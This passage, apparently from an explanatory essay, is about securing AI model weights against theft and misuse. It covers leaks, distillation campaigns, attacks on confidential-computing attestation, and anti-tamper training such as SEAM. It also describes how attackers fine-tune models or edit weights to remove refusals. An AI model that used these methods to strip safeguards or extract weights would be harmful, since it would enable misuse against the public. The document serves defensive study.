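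Meta soon began publishing its models for anyone to download. In a filing with the US Copyright Office, Meta (2024) said that within a week of release people had downloaded the Llama 3 models more than 1.2 million times and shared over 600 modified versions. The 2023 leak is good evidence of how quickly people adapt weights, but Meta apparently decided that keeping its models secret wasn't a priority, so the leak doesn't show much about the harm to an owner who badly wants secrecy.

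### Thefts and leaks since 2023

The Mistral leak that RAND counted happened in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, said that an employee of an early customer had released a compressed copy of an older model, and that the copy carried a watermark. As with LLaMA, the weights seem to have leaked through someone the owner had allowed to have them.

A more conventional theft came to light in late 2026. On 6 October, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. On 9 November it confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, describes the incomplete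 models as incomplete model weights. Such a theft is harder to notice than a missing mine. Fireworks had at first detected no unauthorised access to customers' models, and took about a month to establish that there had been some.

On 24 October intruders also reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of "LLMJacking", in which criminals take over a company's access to AI models and resell it (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million for some victims. Criminals like these have little need for the weights, because a password or access key lets them use the model on computers the victim already pays for.

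Fireworks hosts models and is not a leading AI laboratory. As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights. Some have had lesser accidents. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exposed over 500,000 lines of source code for about three hours, and that some OpenAI customers could briefly select unreleased models. Neither incident is known to have exposed weights.

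This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to use it quietly. The company might not know about the theft, or might prefer not to announce it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who wants a model's abilities doesn't necessarily need its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Alpaca was an early example of distilling someone else's model. Its 52,000 training examples came from OpenAI, whose terms of use prohibited developing competing models.

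By 2026 distillation was happening on a far larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for an ordinary customer's use. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for the same narrow kinds of request across many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

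In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), states that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The advisory is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, partly to train a model released at the start of 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, but its report is specific about how it traced the accounts, and the general charge is probably right.

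A distilled model is an imitation of the original, trained on its answers. The distiller needs its own model to train, a lot of computing power, and enough answers to cover every ability it wants, since it gets only what it asks for. Anthropic warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which makes sense because the distiller chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals.

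Protecting the file doesn't prevent any of this. The owner can encrypt the weights, lock them to particular chips or design them to break when retrained, but customers still need to read the answers they pay for.

The owner can, however, tamper with the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly altering responses to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less from them. A distiller who suspects that some answers are spoiled has to check them all, just as someone clearing a minefield has to check every mine if some have anti-handling devices. According to the advisory, distillers already test the quality of what they collect for this reason. Because the model stays on the owner's servers, unlike a stolen file, the owner can change the alterations whenever distillers learn to recognise them. An honest customer whose requests look suspicious would also get worse answers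 without knowing why.

### The arithmetic of trying again

An attacker can get around a protected file's defenses by distilling the model or by repeatedly attacking the file. With repeated attacks, the difference between a mine and a copied file is a matter of simple probability. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any real minefield or model.

Suppose one mine in ten is trapped, every trap kills, and a soldier can't tell which mines are trapped. The soldier has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each time they lift a mine. The chance of surviving ten lifts is therefore 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, and the chance of surviving twenty is about 12 per cent.

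Suppose a thief has stolen weights that resist retraining. Each attempt to retrain them costs $200 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time. A failed attempt ruins the copy, so the thief starts again from a fresh one. On average, success takes 1/0.05 = 20 attempts and costs $4,000.

| Attempts | Soldier still alive | Thief has succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 40% |
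| 20 | 12% | 64% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 95% |

The trap in the weights works 95 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for the minefield's. Even so, repeated attempts make the thief more likely to succeed, while they eventually get the soldier killed.

An army is somewhere between the two. It can send another soldier after the first one dies, and at these odds it would gain nine mines for each death on average. A commander willing to accept those losses could also keep taking mines despite the trap, though most commanders would find the losses terrible. In Phuoc Tuy the Viet Cong learned how the device worked and reduced their losses to perhaps one death for every 67 mines.

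If a better defence raises the cost of each attempt a thousandfold, to $200,000, the thief's expected cost rises from $4,000 to $4 million. A 95 per cent chance of success still takes 59 attempts, which would cost $11.8 million instead of $11,800. The odds in the table stay the same.

A defence could also leave the price of an attempt at $200 but make success a thousand times less likely. The expected cost would again be $4 million, but for 20,000 attempts. If each took three hours, like Alpaca's training, one set of machines would need almost seven years. The thief could shorten this by renting more machines to run many attempts at once, each on its own copy of the weights, whereas a captured mine can't be copied.

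The example assumes that attempts are independent. In practice a thief learns from failures, so later attempts should have better odds. But the 5 per cent might instead reflect doubt about whether a particular method works at all. If it doesn't, repeating it will always fail, and the thief has to find another, which may take skill as well as money. Researchers have to measure how much real defences add to the thief's costs by attacking protected models in many different ways.

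Even if a defence defeated every known attack, a thief could always retrain the model so extensively that little of the original remained, or build a new one. Protection can therefore make misusing copied weights, at most, roughly as hard as getting the same abilities some other way.

### When a higher price is enough

A cost of $4 million would stop a hobbyist and most small criminal groups, but not a government or a large company that would otherwise face a training bill like the $78 million RAND cited for GPT-4. The theft would look like a poor bargain next to DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million, but the NSA, CISA and FBI call that figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

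A thief also has no reason to spend millions on a protected model if an open-weight model without the protection is nearly as good. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China have a similar weakness. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut the restrictions, because it lets Chinese developers build abilities by drawing on American models. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so the restrictions still slow it down. Both can be true, since distillation can take fewer resources than developing the same abilities independently and still require advanced chips.

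Delaying the new holder of a model can be more useful than costing them the equivalent in money, because models age quickly. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and expects that to become twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. A defence that took a commercial rival six months to defeat would leave the rival with a model about one generation old. That may be enough for a company that mainly wants to protect its sales. The delay is much less useful if the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since the help would be just as dangerous six months later.

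Removing the protection also has to be hard enough to deter everyone who might publish the result, because once one person posts the altered weights, everyone else can download them. This works well if the people able to remove the protection prefer to keep the model to themselves, as an intelligence service probably would, and the people who would give it away can't remove it. But some organisations can do the work and then give away the result. If the American agencies are right about Kimi K3, Moonshot went to the trouble of extracting abilities from Claude and then released the resulting model to the public.

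## Weights that run only on approved hardware

A thief can retrain fresh copies of a stolen model only if the weights are readable. An owner can prevent this by encrypting the weights and keeping the key in hardware that releases it only under approved conditions. Every copy the thief makes of the encrypted file will also be unreadable. The weights are harder to protect while the model is in use, because a computer has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them.

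### Why software cannot protect itself

If a developer relies on software alone, whoever holds the program that runs the model can remove any check on which computer it is on or how often it has been used. They can also get around a usage limit by saving a copy before the first run and restoring it when the count runs out.

In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed how little hardware would be enough to solve this problem. A one-time program runs on a single input of the user's choice and then stops working. The user learns the output and nothing else about the program. Anyone can copy the software, but it runs only with keys from very simple memory devices, which the design assumes nobody can copy.

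The owner converts the program into a garbled circuit, a network of logic gates that works on random-looking keys instead of zeros and ones. Each input bit has two possible keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and each memory device holds one such pair. When the user requests one of the two keys, the device outputs it, flips an internal switch and releases nothing more. With one key for each bit, the user can compute the answer for that input. Any other input would need at least one key that the devices never released, so extra copies of the software don't help.

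This design would be impractical for a language model, because each garbled circuit works only once and the model needs a new calculation for every token. If a model with 7 billion weights needs 100 logic gates per weight to produce a token, and the circuit stores 16 bytes per gate, the circuit for one token would take up about 11 terabytes. This estimate is crude, but a better one would hardly make the design look practical. The memory devices it needs are also not for sale, which a blog post with the same title, *One-Time Programs* (2022), gives as the likely reason nobody uses such programs. The post describes an attempt to build them from hardware that phones and cloud services already contain.

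Goldwasser and colleagues also considered an older design, a shielded processor that holds a secret key and decrypts a program's instructions as it runs them. They thought it too complicated and too expensive, and objected that the processor uses its key at every step, so a single leak of that key would undo all the protection. A one-time memory never accesses the key that the user didn't ask for, so much less can leak. The chips now used for confidential computing are much closer to the shielded processor, because that design can run a large program as often as the owner wants. Manufacturers have dealt with the cost, but leaking keys remain a problem.

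### Hiding how a program works

An owner could instead hand out an obfuscated model, which is scrambled so that it answers normally but reveals nothing about its weights. Ideally, it would be a "virtual black box", meaning that its holder could work out nothing from the code beyond what they could learn by sending inputs and reading the outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) proves that no method can achieve this for every program.

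The core of the proof uses two small programs. The first contains two secret numbers, and outputs the second number if someone enters the first, and zero otherwise. The other program takes a program as input and tests whether it turns the first secret number into the second. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can run this test on the first program and see it pass. The code therefore reveals something that the outputs do not, because someone who can only send inputs and read outputs will almost never guess the first secret number, and so cannot tell the first program from one that always outputs zero. Barak and colleagues then combine the two into a single program whose entire source code the holder can recover.

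They call this counterexample "somewhat contrived", and it doesn't show that anyone can unscramble a given useful program, such as a language model. They also proposed weaker definitions of obfuscation that their proof does not rule out. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to meet one of these definitions under well-studied assumptions, but their method is far too slow for a large model. In principle, someone could still scramble a model so well that nobody could read its weights or fine-tune them directly.

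Such a model would suit an owner who worries that someone will remove its safeguards. It would do little against theft, because the thief could run the obfuscated version. Barak and colleagues point out in a footnote that one thing anyone can compute from an obfuscated program is the obfuscated program itself.

Quantum physics may offer a way around this, since an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, asked whether such a state could serve as a program that its holder can run but not duplicate. In an idealised setting, it can for any family of functions that nobody can efficiently learn from inputs and outputs. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) describes a later result that, under certain assumptions, some such functions cannot be protected once the attacker holds an actual program. The work is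 far from practical use, and language models may not meet the condition about learning, since distillers already learn a good deal from the models' answers.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The practical design keeps the weights encrypted until they reach chips that the owner has decided to trust. Starting the model takes several steps:

1. The owner encrypts the file and keeps the key on a separate key server. The encrypted file can then sit on any disk.
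2. The computer that will run the model starts a protected virtual machine. This is a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the administrator of the real computer cannot read it.
3. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The signed statement is called an attestation. The AI chip produces one too.
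4. The owner's key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, passes them to the AI chip over an encrypted connection and starts answering requests. When the computer shuts down, the key and the readable weights disappear from its memory.

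A thief who gets only the encrypted file has no realistic way to read it. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so repeated attempts are useless even with a million copies of the file, although they do help a thief who holds weights that resist retraining. The thief therefore has to get the key or attack the computer that uses it.

The owner also has to choose the approved software carefully. An attestation only shows which program is running, so an approved program with a flaw that lets users download the weights will still pass the check.

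Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of models run on one machine with the protection switched on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion weights produced about 1.5 per cent less text on four chips and about 3 per cent less on eight. Badly configured software lost 30 to 40 per cent of its speed, and training on eight chips lost 10 to 13 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in a low figure, but they made the comparison under matching conditions and reported the bad results as well.

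According to *CloakLM* (2026), weights are not encrypted in the memory of Nvidia's AI chips. The chips control which programs may read that memory, but decrypting the weights for every calculation would slow the chip down too much. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there, but they measured only speed and took the security for granted. *CloakLM* is probably right, since it examines the memory specifically and gives a reason for the design. The memory is in the same package as the chip, which makes it much harder to reach than the removable memory modules beside an ordinary processor. But someone who got inside the package, or past the access control, would find weights they could use immediately.

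### Modules that erase their own keys

Banks and certificate authorities have long kept their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers built to resist tampering by whoever holds them. The American and Canadian governments test these modules against the FIPS 140-3 standard, which has four levels. At level 2, tampering must leave visible signs. A level 3 module must have a strong enclosure, and if it has a cover or door, opening it must make the module erase its unprotected keys. A level 4 module must have a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and triggers immediate erasure. It must also protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers use to make a chip malfunction.

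IBM's 4769, a card that fits inside a server, reached level 4 under the previous version of the standard. If its sensors detect physical penetration or an unusual temperature or voltage, the card destroys its keys and permanently stops working. A battery keeps the sensors running while the card is in storage or in transit, so an attacker cannot disable them by unplugging the card.

Hardware that erases its decryption key when someone tampers with it is the closest working equivalent of an anti-handling device. The erasure cannot be undone, and the captor is left with a useless file. Erasing a 256-bit key, which is only 32 bytes long, would make an encrypted file the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) unreadable.

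Erasing a key also does much less harm than setting off a mine. A technician who drops the module may lose a day's work while the owner restores the key from a backup elsewhere. Erasure doesn't damage anyone else's computer, so the owner has little reason to worry about criminal laws on malicious code. But a captor risks only the module, and may be able to destroy a few identical ones to learn how to open the next.

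Sensors also react only to the kinds of attack their designers anticipated. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge extracted keys from an earlier IBM module, the 4758, which had also passed the hardest physical tests. They used a flaw in the commands the module accepted from ordinary users, so its sensors had nothing to detect.

A more basic limitation is that none of these modules can run a large language model. They protect keys and do small calculations with them, so they have to release the key to a more powerful computer, or decrypt the weights and pass them on. A captor who takes a machine while it is running may therefore find the weights in its memory, even if the module works perfectly. To prevent this, the tamper response would also have to shut down the AI chips and clear their memory before the captor could read it.

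Chipmakers are adding physical protection to some ordinary chips. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon of its Versal Gen 2 line. Manufacturers use such chips in equipment that leaves their control, where a captor could otherwise grind away the packaging and read signals from the back of the chip. Data-centre processors have so far had no comparable protection, and researchers have exploited this.

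### Breaking the protection for less than $1,000

A processor with confidential computing encrypts the data it writes to memory, but that data travels over wires on the motherboard. Someone who can open the machine can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, to watch or interfere with the traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, so manufacturers could regard this as a remote danger. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

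Theirs was one of several such attacks:

| Attack | Made public | Equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Took sensitive data from protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | October 2025 | About $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD protected virtual machine |
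| DDRop | September 2026 | "Low-cost" | Forged Intel attestations and interfered with protected virtual machines from both companies |

Battering RAM came from the same team as BadRAM, a 2024 attack that broke AMD's protection and, according to SecurityWeek, took $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where many of the team work, says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still vulnerable and that the attack leaves no trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* attributes WireTap to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, the universities that also led TEE.fail. According to a comparison quoted in The Hacker News (2025), WireTap mostly breaches confidentiality and Battering RAM mostly breaches integrity, but either attack makes the protection easy to break.

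The loss of an attestation key is particularly serious for an owner of model weights, because an attacker who has one can sign a statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine protected machine. The owner's key server would accept the signature and send the decryption key to that computer, where the attacker could read everything. Chuang and colleagues showed that this works with AI hardware too. They passed off the attestation of an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own, which let them run AI programs with no protection while appearing to have it. None of these groups reports having taken a leading laboratory's weights, but an attacker with a forged attestation would need to do little more to decrypt them.

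An attacker can also work away from the owner's data centre. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor with current software, the attacker can buy a server, open it at home and use its key to certify other machines. An engineer facing an unfamiliar mine cannot first buy one from the manufacturer to practise on.

#### Why the weakness is hard to repair

Both Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit a simplification in how the processors encrypt memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can therefore learn to recognise recurring values without finding the key. Older Intel processors for personal computers had a stronger scheme, but Chuang and colleagues note that it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, against up to 1 terabyte in the server version. Even the smallest LLaMA model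 would not have fit in 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some security to make room for large programs, including large AI models.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, exploited a different gap. The processors can check that the contents of memory are properly encrypted, but not that they are current. DDRop stops some new data from reaching memory, so the processor keeps using the old data. The device is small, runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. Earlier equipment for the same type of memory was bulky and had to slow the machine down, which made it easier to notice. The attacker also needs control of the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), and TEE.fail has a similar requirement (*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

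Intel and AMD consider most of these attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position on such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, for the same reason, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from members of the Battering RAM team. A software update could not repair the encryption in current processors, as Intel told Chuang and colleagues. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will drop SGX in favour of its newer protection system, TDX. That alone won't help, because TEE.fail and DDRop both affect TDX.

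The companies have a point, because they designed these processors for data centres, where a cloud company guards the building and the customer mainly fears its software and administrators. But customers often buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the company that runs the machine, whose staff can open the case. KU Leuven mentions maintenance workers and government surveillance as possible threats. An owner who sends encrypted weights to a foreign customer, or puts them in a device that an enemy may capture, has even less reason to be reassured by the manufacturers' answer.

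#### Checking where the machine is

Until new processors arrive, the best available remedy is to identify the machine requesting the key. *TEE Anchor* proposes verifying which organisation manages the machine, since the attack fails if the attacker cannot touch the hardware. Chuang and colleagues suggest going further and accepting only individual processors on a list of those the owner knows to be in a secure place. An attestation key from a server the thief bought should then be useless, because that server's processor would not be on the list.

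A laboratory that runs its model in a few data centres can keep a list of approved machines, so a thief has to reach one of them or bribe someone who can. But much of the protection then comes from the locks and guards around those machines. The anti-lift devices in Phuoc Tuy also needed a guard, though a building is easier to guard than 11 kilometres of wire.

Guards do not stop software attacks, and researchers reported several against AMD processors in 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets a malicious host read and alter a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind an older AMD processor's attestation keys. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. An administrator could use any of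 these attacks without opening the case. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, but the update cannot restore the secrecy of a key that has already been extracted.

The connection to the machine can also be insecure. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised computer after the other party has checked a legitimate one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A key server that relied on such a connection could therefore send the key to the compromised computer.

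Confidential computing protects weights well against a thief who copies files over a network, but less well against someone who controls the machine. It should still be worth the 1 to 3 per cent overhead, because without it anyone with administrator access can read the weights.

### Models inside phone apps

Many phone apps contain small AI models for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards, so that the apps can work quickly and without a network. This puts the developers' models on hardware that strangers own. Mengwei Xu and colleagues examined popular Android apps in 2019 and found that developers had encrypted only about a fifth of the models inside.

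A larger study by Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), covered 46,753 apps from American and Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 that used machine learning, and 41 per cent of those did nothing to protect their models, so anyone could take the model out of the app's installation file. The researchers then tested apps that did have protection and extracted the models from 66 per cent of them by watching the apps run, with techniques they called unsophisticated. If that rate held for all the protected apps, someone could take the model from about four in five of the 1,468.

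Encryption failed so often because the app has to contain the key, or fetch it, and then decrypt the model into ordinary memory, which the phone's owner can read. Most phones have a protected area for payment details and passwords, but it is normally too small or too slow for an AI model. An army that puts encrypted weights in a drone without a tamper response has the same problem, because whoever captures the drone also gets the key.

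The figures are several years old, and developers may have improved since. These developers also had less to lose than a leading AI laboratory. A competitor who copied a company's face recognition model might take some of its revenue, but few of these models would be dangerous if stolen.

### How strong an attacker to plan for

The 2024 RAND report on model weights sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop:

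| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional working opportunistically | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
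| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An amateur on this scale could afford the equipment for TEE.fail, but would also need the researchers' skill and a way to reach a suitable machine. For anyone at level 3 or above, the price of the equipment is no obstacle, and a syndicate could spend nearly its whole million on bribing a technician.

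RAND recommended confidential computing as one measure among many, and thought that no company could yet reach level 5. It said that reaching that level would require, among other things, new hardware that keeps the weights inside and lets users only send requests and receive answers, as a hardware security module does for keys. An AI chip with a proper tamper response would be much like the shielded processor that Goldwasser and colleagues dismissed as impractical in 2008. Such a chip might be less impractical now that a single model can be worth billions of dollars.

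The commitments published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have been more modest, and none promised level 5 on RAND's scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced over 100 security measures, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. They were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that singled the company out. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year used RAND's scale, recommending level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI had argued in 2024 for AI chips that can prove their identity and receive the weights in encrypted form.

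These commitments are hard to check from outside, because a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers. The levels also describe the whole organisation, so a laboratory may encrypt every copy of its weights and still fall short of level 3 if one employee, acting alone, can approve new software for the key server.

### Why open release ends the protection

Encryption protects weights only while the owner controls who gets the key. An owner who publishes an open-weight model gives everyone a readable file, and later changes to the key server don't affect it. A tamper response doesn't protect the weights either, because the new holder can read them without tampering with anything.

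As a compromise, an owner could publish the encrypted weights and run a server that sends the key to any approved chip. People could then run the model on their own machines, but they couldn't inspect the weights or fine-tune them freely, and being able to do so is much of the reason for wanting an open model. The model would also stop working if the owner shut down the server.

Under the compromise, the owner could also no longer require that the machines stay in guarded buildings, which is the best defence against physical attacks. Anyone could buy an approved server and try to break into it in private for as long as they liked. The first person to succeed could publish the decrypted weights.

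## Models trained to break when retrained

Once an owner has published readable weights, any trap has to be in the weights themselves. Several research groups have therefore tried to train models that lose their general ability when someone fine-tunes them for harm. A thief could still run such a model, but trying to remove its safeguards would ruin it. Of all the protections for weights, this comes closest to an anti-handling device.

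### Blocking one task in a small model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set themselves a modest goal. Someone who wanted to adapt their model to a harmful task should do no better than if they had started with random weights. They measured the attacker's advantage as a difference, with the same amount of data on both sides:

advantage = best score from fine-tuning the released model − best score from fine-tuning random weights

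The defence works if the advantage is zero or less.

The researchers used a very small version of BERT, an early language model from Google, and a collection of professional biographies. The wanted task was to identify each person's profession, and the unwanted task was to identify their gender. Pronouns made gender too easy to identify, since even a model with random weights got over 90 per cent right after ten examples, so the researchers changed every pronoun to "they" or "their".

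Their training loop simulates the attack it is meant to prevent:

1. Copy the model and train the copy to identify gender for K steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure the copy's error on gender after each step, and the original model's error on professions.
3. Adjust the original model's weights to make the gender errors larger and the profession error smaller.
4. Discard the copy and repeat.

In symbols, the third step reduces ℓ_d − (1/K)(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_K), where ℓ_d is the error on professions and ℓ_k is the error on gender after k steps of the simulated attack. A model that always named the wrong gender would have a high gender error, but an attacker could get the right answers by reversing its output. The simulated attacker therefore recalibrates the copy's output before the error is measured.

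After 50,000 rounds, the researchers attacked the protected model with 50 fine-tuning trials using different settings, and repeated this six times. They even let the attacker choose settings using the test data. The model learned to identify gender hardly better than one with random weights, regardless of the number of examples. An older method, which tries to erase information without simulating an attack, made no visible difference. Simulating 16 steps of an attack was enough to protect the model against attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

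The model remained good at identifying professions, as expected, since the loop had trained it to do so. Henderson and colleagues left open whether honest users could still fine-tune it for other tasks. The method only removes the advantage an attacker would get from starting with a trained model instead of training one from scratch. It doesn't make the model destroy itself, despite the paper's title.

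### Tying harmful and useful training together

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) tried to make the model break under harmful retraining. They argued that the earlier design failed against stronger attacks because it did not connect harmful learning with useful learning. Their method, SEAM, uses the gradients to connect the two.

A gradient has one number for each weight and points in the direction that increases the model's error fastest. Fine-tuning moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful answers and g_b the gradient for ordinary, useful ones. If an attacker takes a step of size η to reduce the error on harmful answers, the error on useful answers changes by about −η(g_a · g_b). The error on useful answers therefore falls when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and rises when they point in broadly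 opposite directions.

A made-up model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose g_a is (1, 0), g_b is (0.8, 0.6) and η is 0.1. The attacker's step reduces the harmful error by 0.1 and the useful error by 0.08, so the model improves at both. If training has changed g_b to (−0.8, 0.6), the same step still reduces the harmful error by 0.1 but increases the useful error by 0.08.

SEAM trains the model to reduce the sum L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd, with α set to 1 and β to 0.01:

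| Term | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction, L_sd | cos(g_a, g_b) | Make the harmful and useful gradients point in opposite directions |
| Unlearning, L_ul | −(error on harmful answers) | Move the model further from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps |
| Utility preservation, L_up | error on refusals | Teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps it stable |

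In practice, SEAM uses a logarithm of the harmful error to keep the unlearning term from wrecking the model. When the researchers left out the self-destruction term, attacks no longer damaged the model's general ability. Without the unlearning term, attacks did less damage, and without the refusals, the model performed close to chance even before an attack.

The self-destruction term is hard to compute because training requires knowing how each gradient would change if the weights changed. For 7 billion weights, a full table of those changes would have about 5 × 10^19 entries. SEAM instead calculates the gradients at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones, and estimates the change from the difference. Even with this shortcut, training took about three times as long as without the term.

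The procedure needs only 500 training steps. It uses 4,000 harmful questions and answers from the public BeaverTails collection, refusals written by GPT-4o, and 4,000 ordinary examples from the Alpaca data that the Stanford group published in 2023.

### Results under stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The standard attack fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. They strengthened the attack by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

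The table gives averages over 20 runs for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The harmfulness score comes from a program that classifies the model's answers. General ability is the average score on four standard tests, mostly multiple choice, where guessing gets roughly 25.

| Learning rate | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
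| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The unprotected model became harmful and lost almost none of its ability. After a moderate attack, the protected model still wrote fluent refusals, though its ability had dropped by several points. After a strong attack, it produced only commas and scattered short words, so the zeros in the harmfulness column mean that it could no longer write anything useful.

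The results for the other four models were less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. By that standard, two of the twenty attacks on these models succeeded. One left a Llama 3 model with a harmfulness of 17.5 and an ability of 40.4, and the other left a larger Llama 3 model at 12.6 and 35.5. Both models were far less harmful than the unprotected versions, which scored above 77. However, the researchers don't point out that these two results meet their own definition of a compromised model.

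Protection also reduced the ability of some models more than others. Before any attack, Llama 2 had lost less than one point, but the larger Llama 3 model had dropped from 61.5 to 55.2. A company that publishes a model to compete with others would hesitate to accept a six-point loss.

The researchers also tried attacks meant to get around the trap, such as mixing honest data with the harmful data or training slowly for much longer. On Llama 2, these attacks all stayed below the threshold, though several came close, with harmfulness scores between 9 and 10. Another attack, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusals and involves no training, succeeded 98 per cent of the time against SEAM and 99 per cent against the unprotected model. Extra training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36 per cent.

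That result exposes a gap in the design, because a trap triggered by training cannot respond to an attack that doesn't train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) independently confirmed that an attacker can get past SEAM's refusals without fine-tuning.

### Other traps

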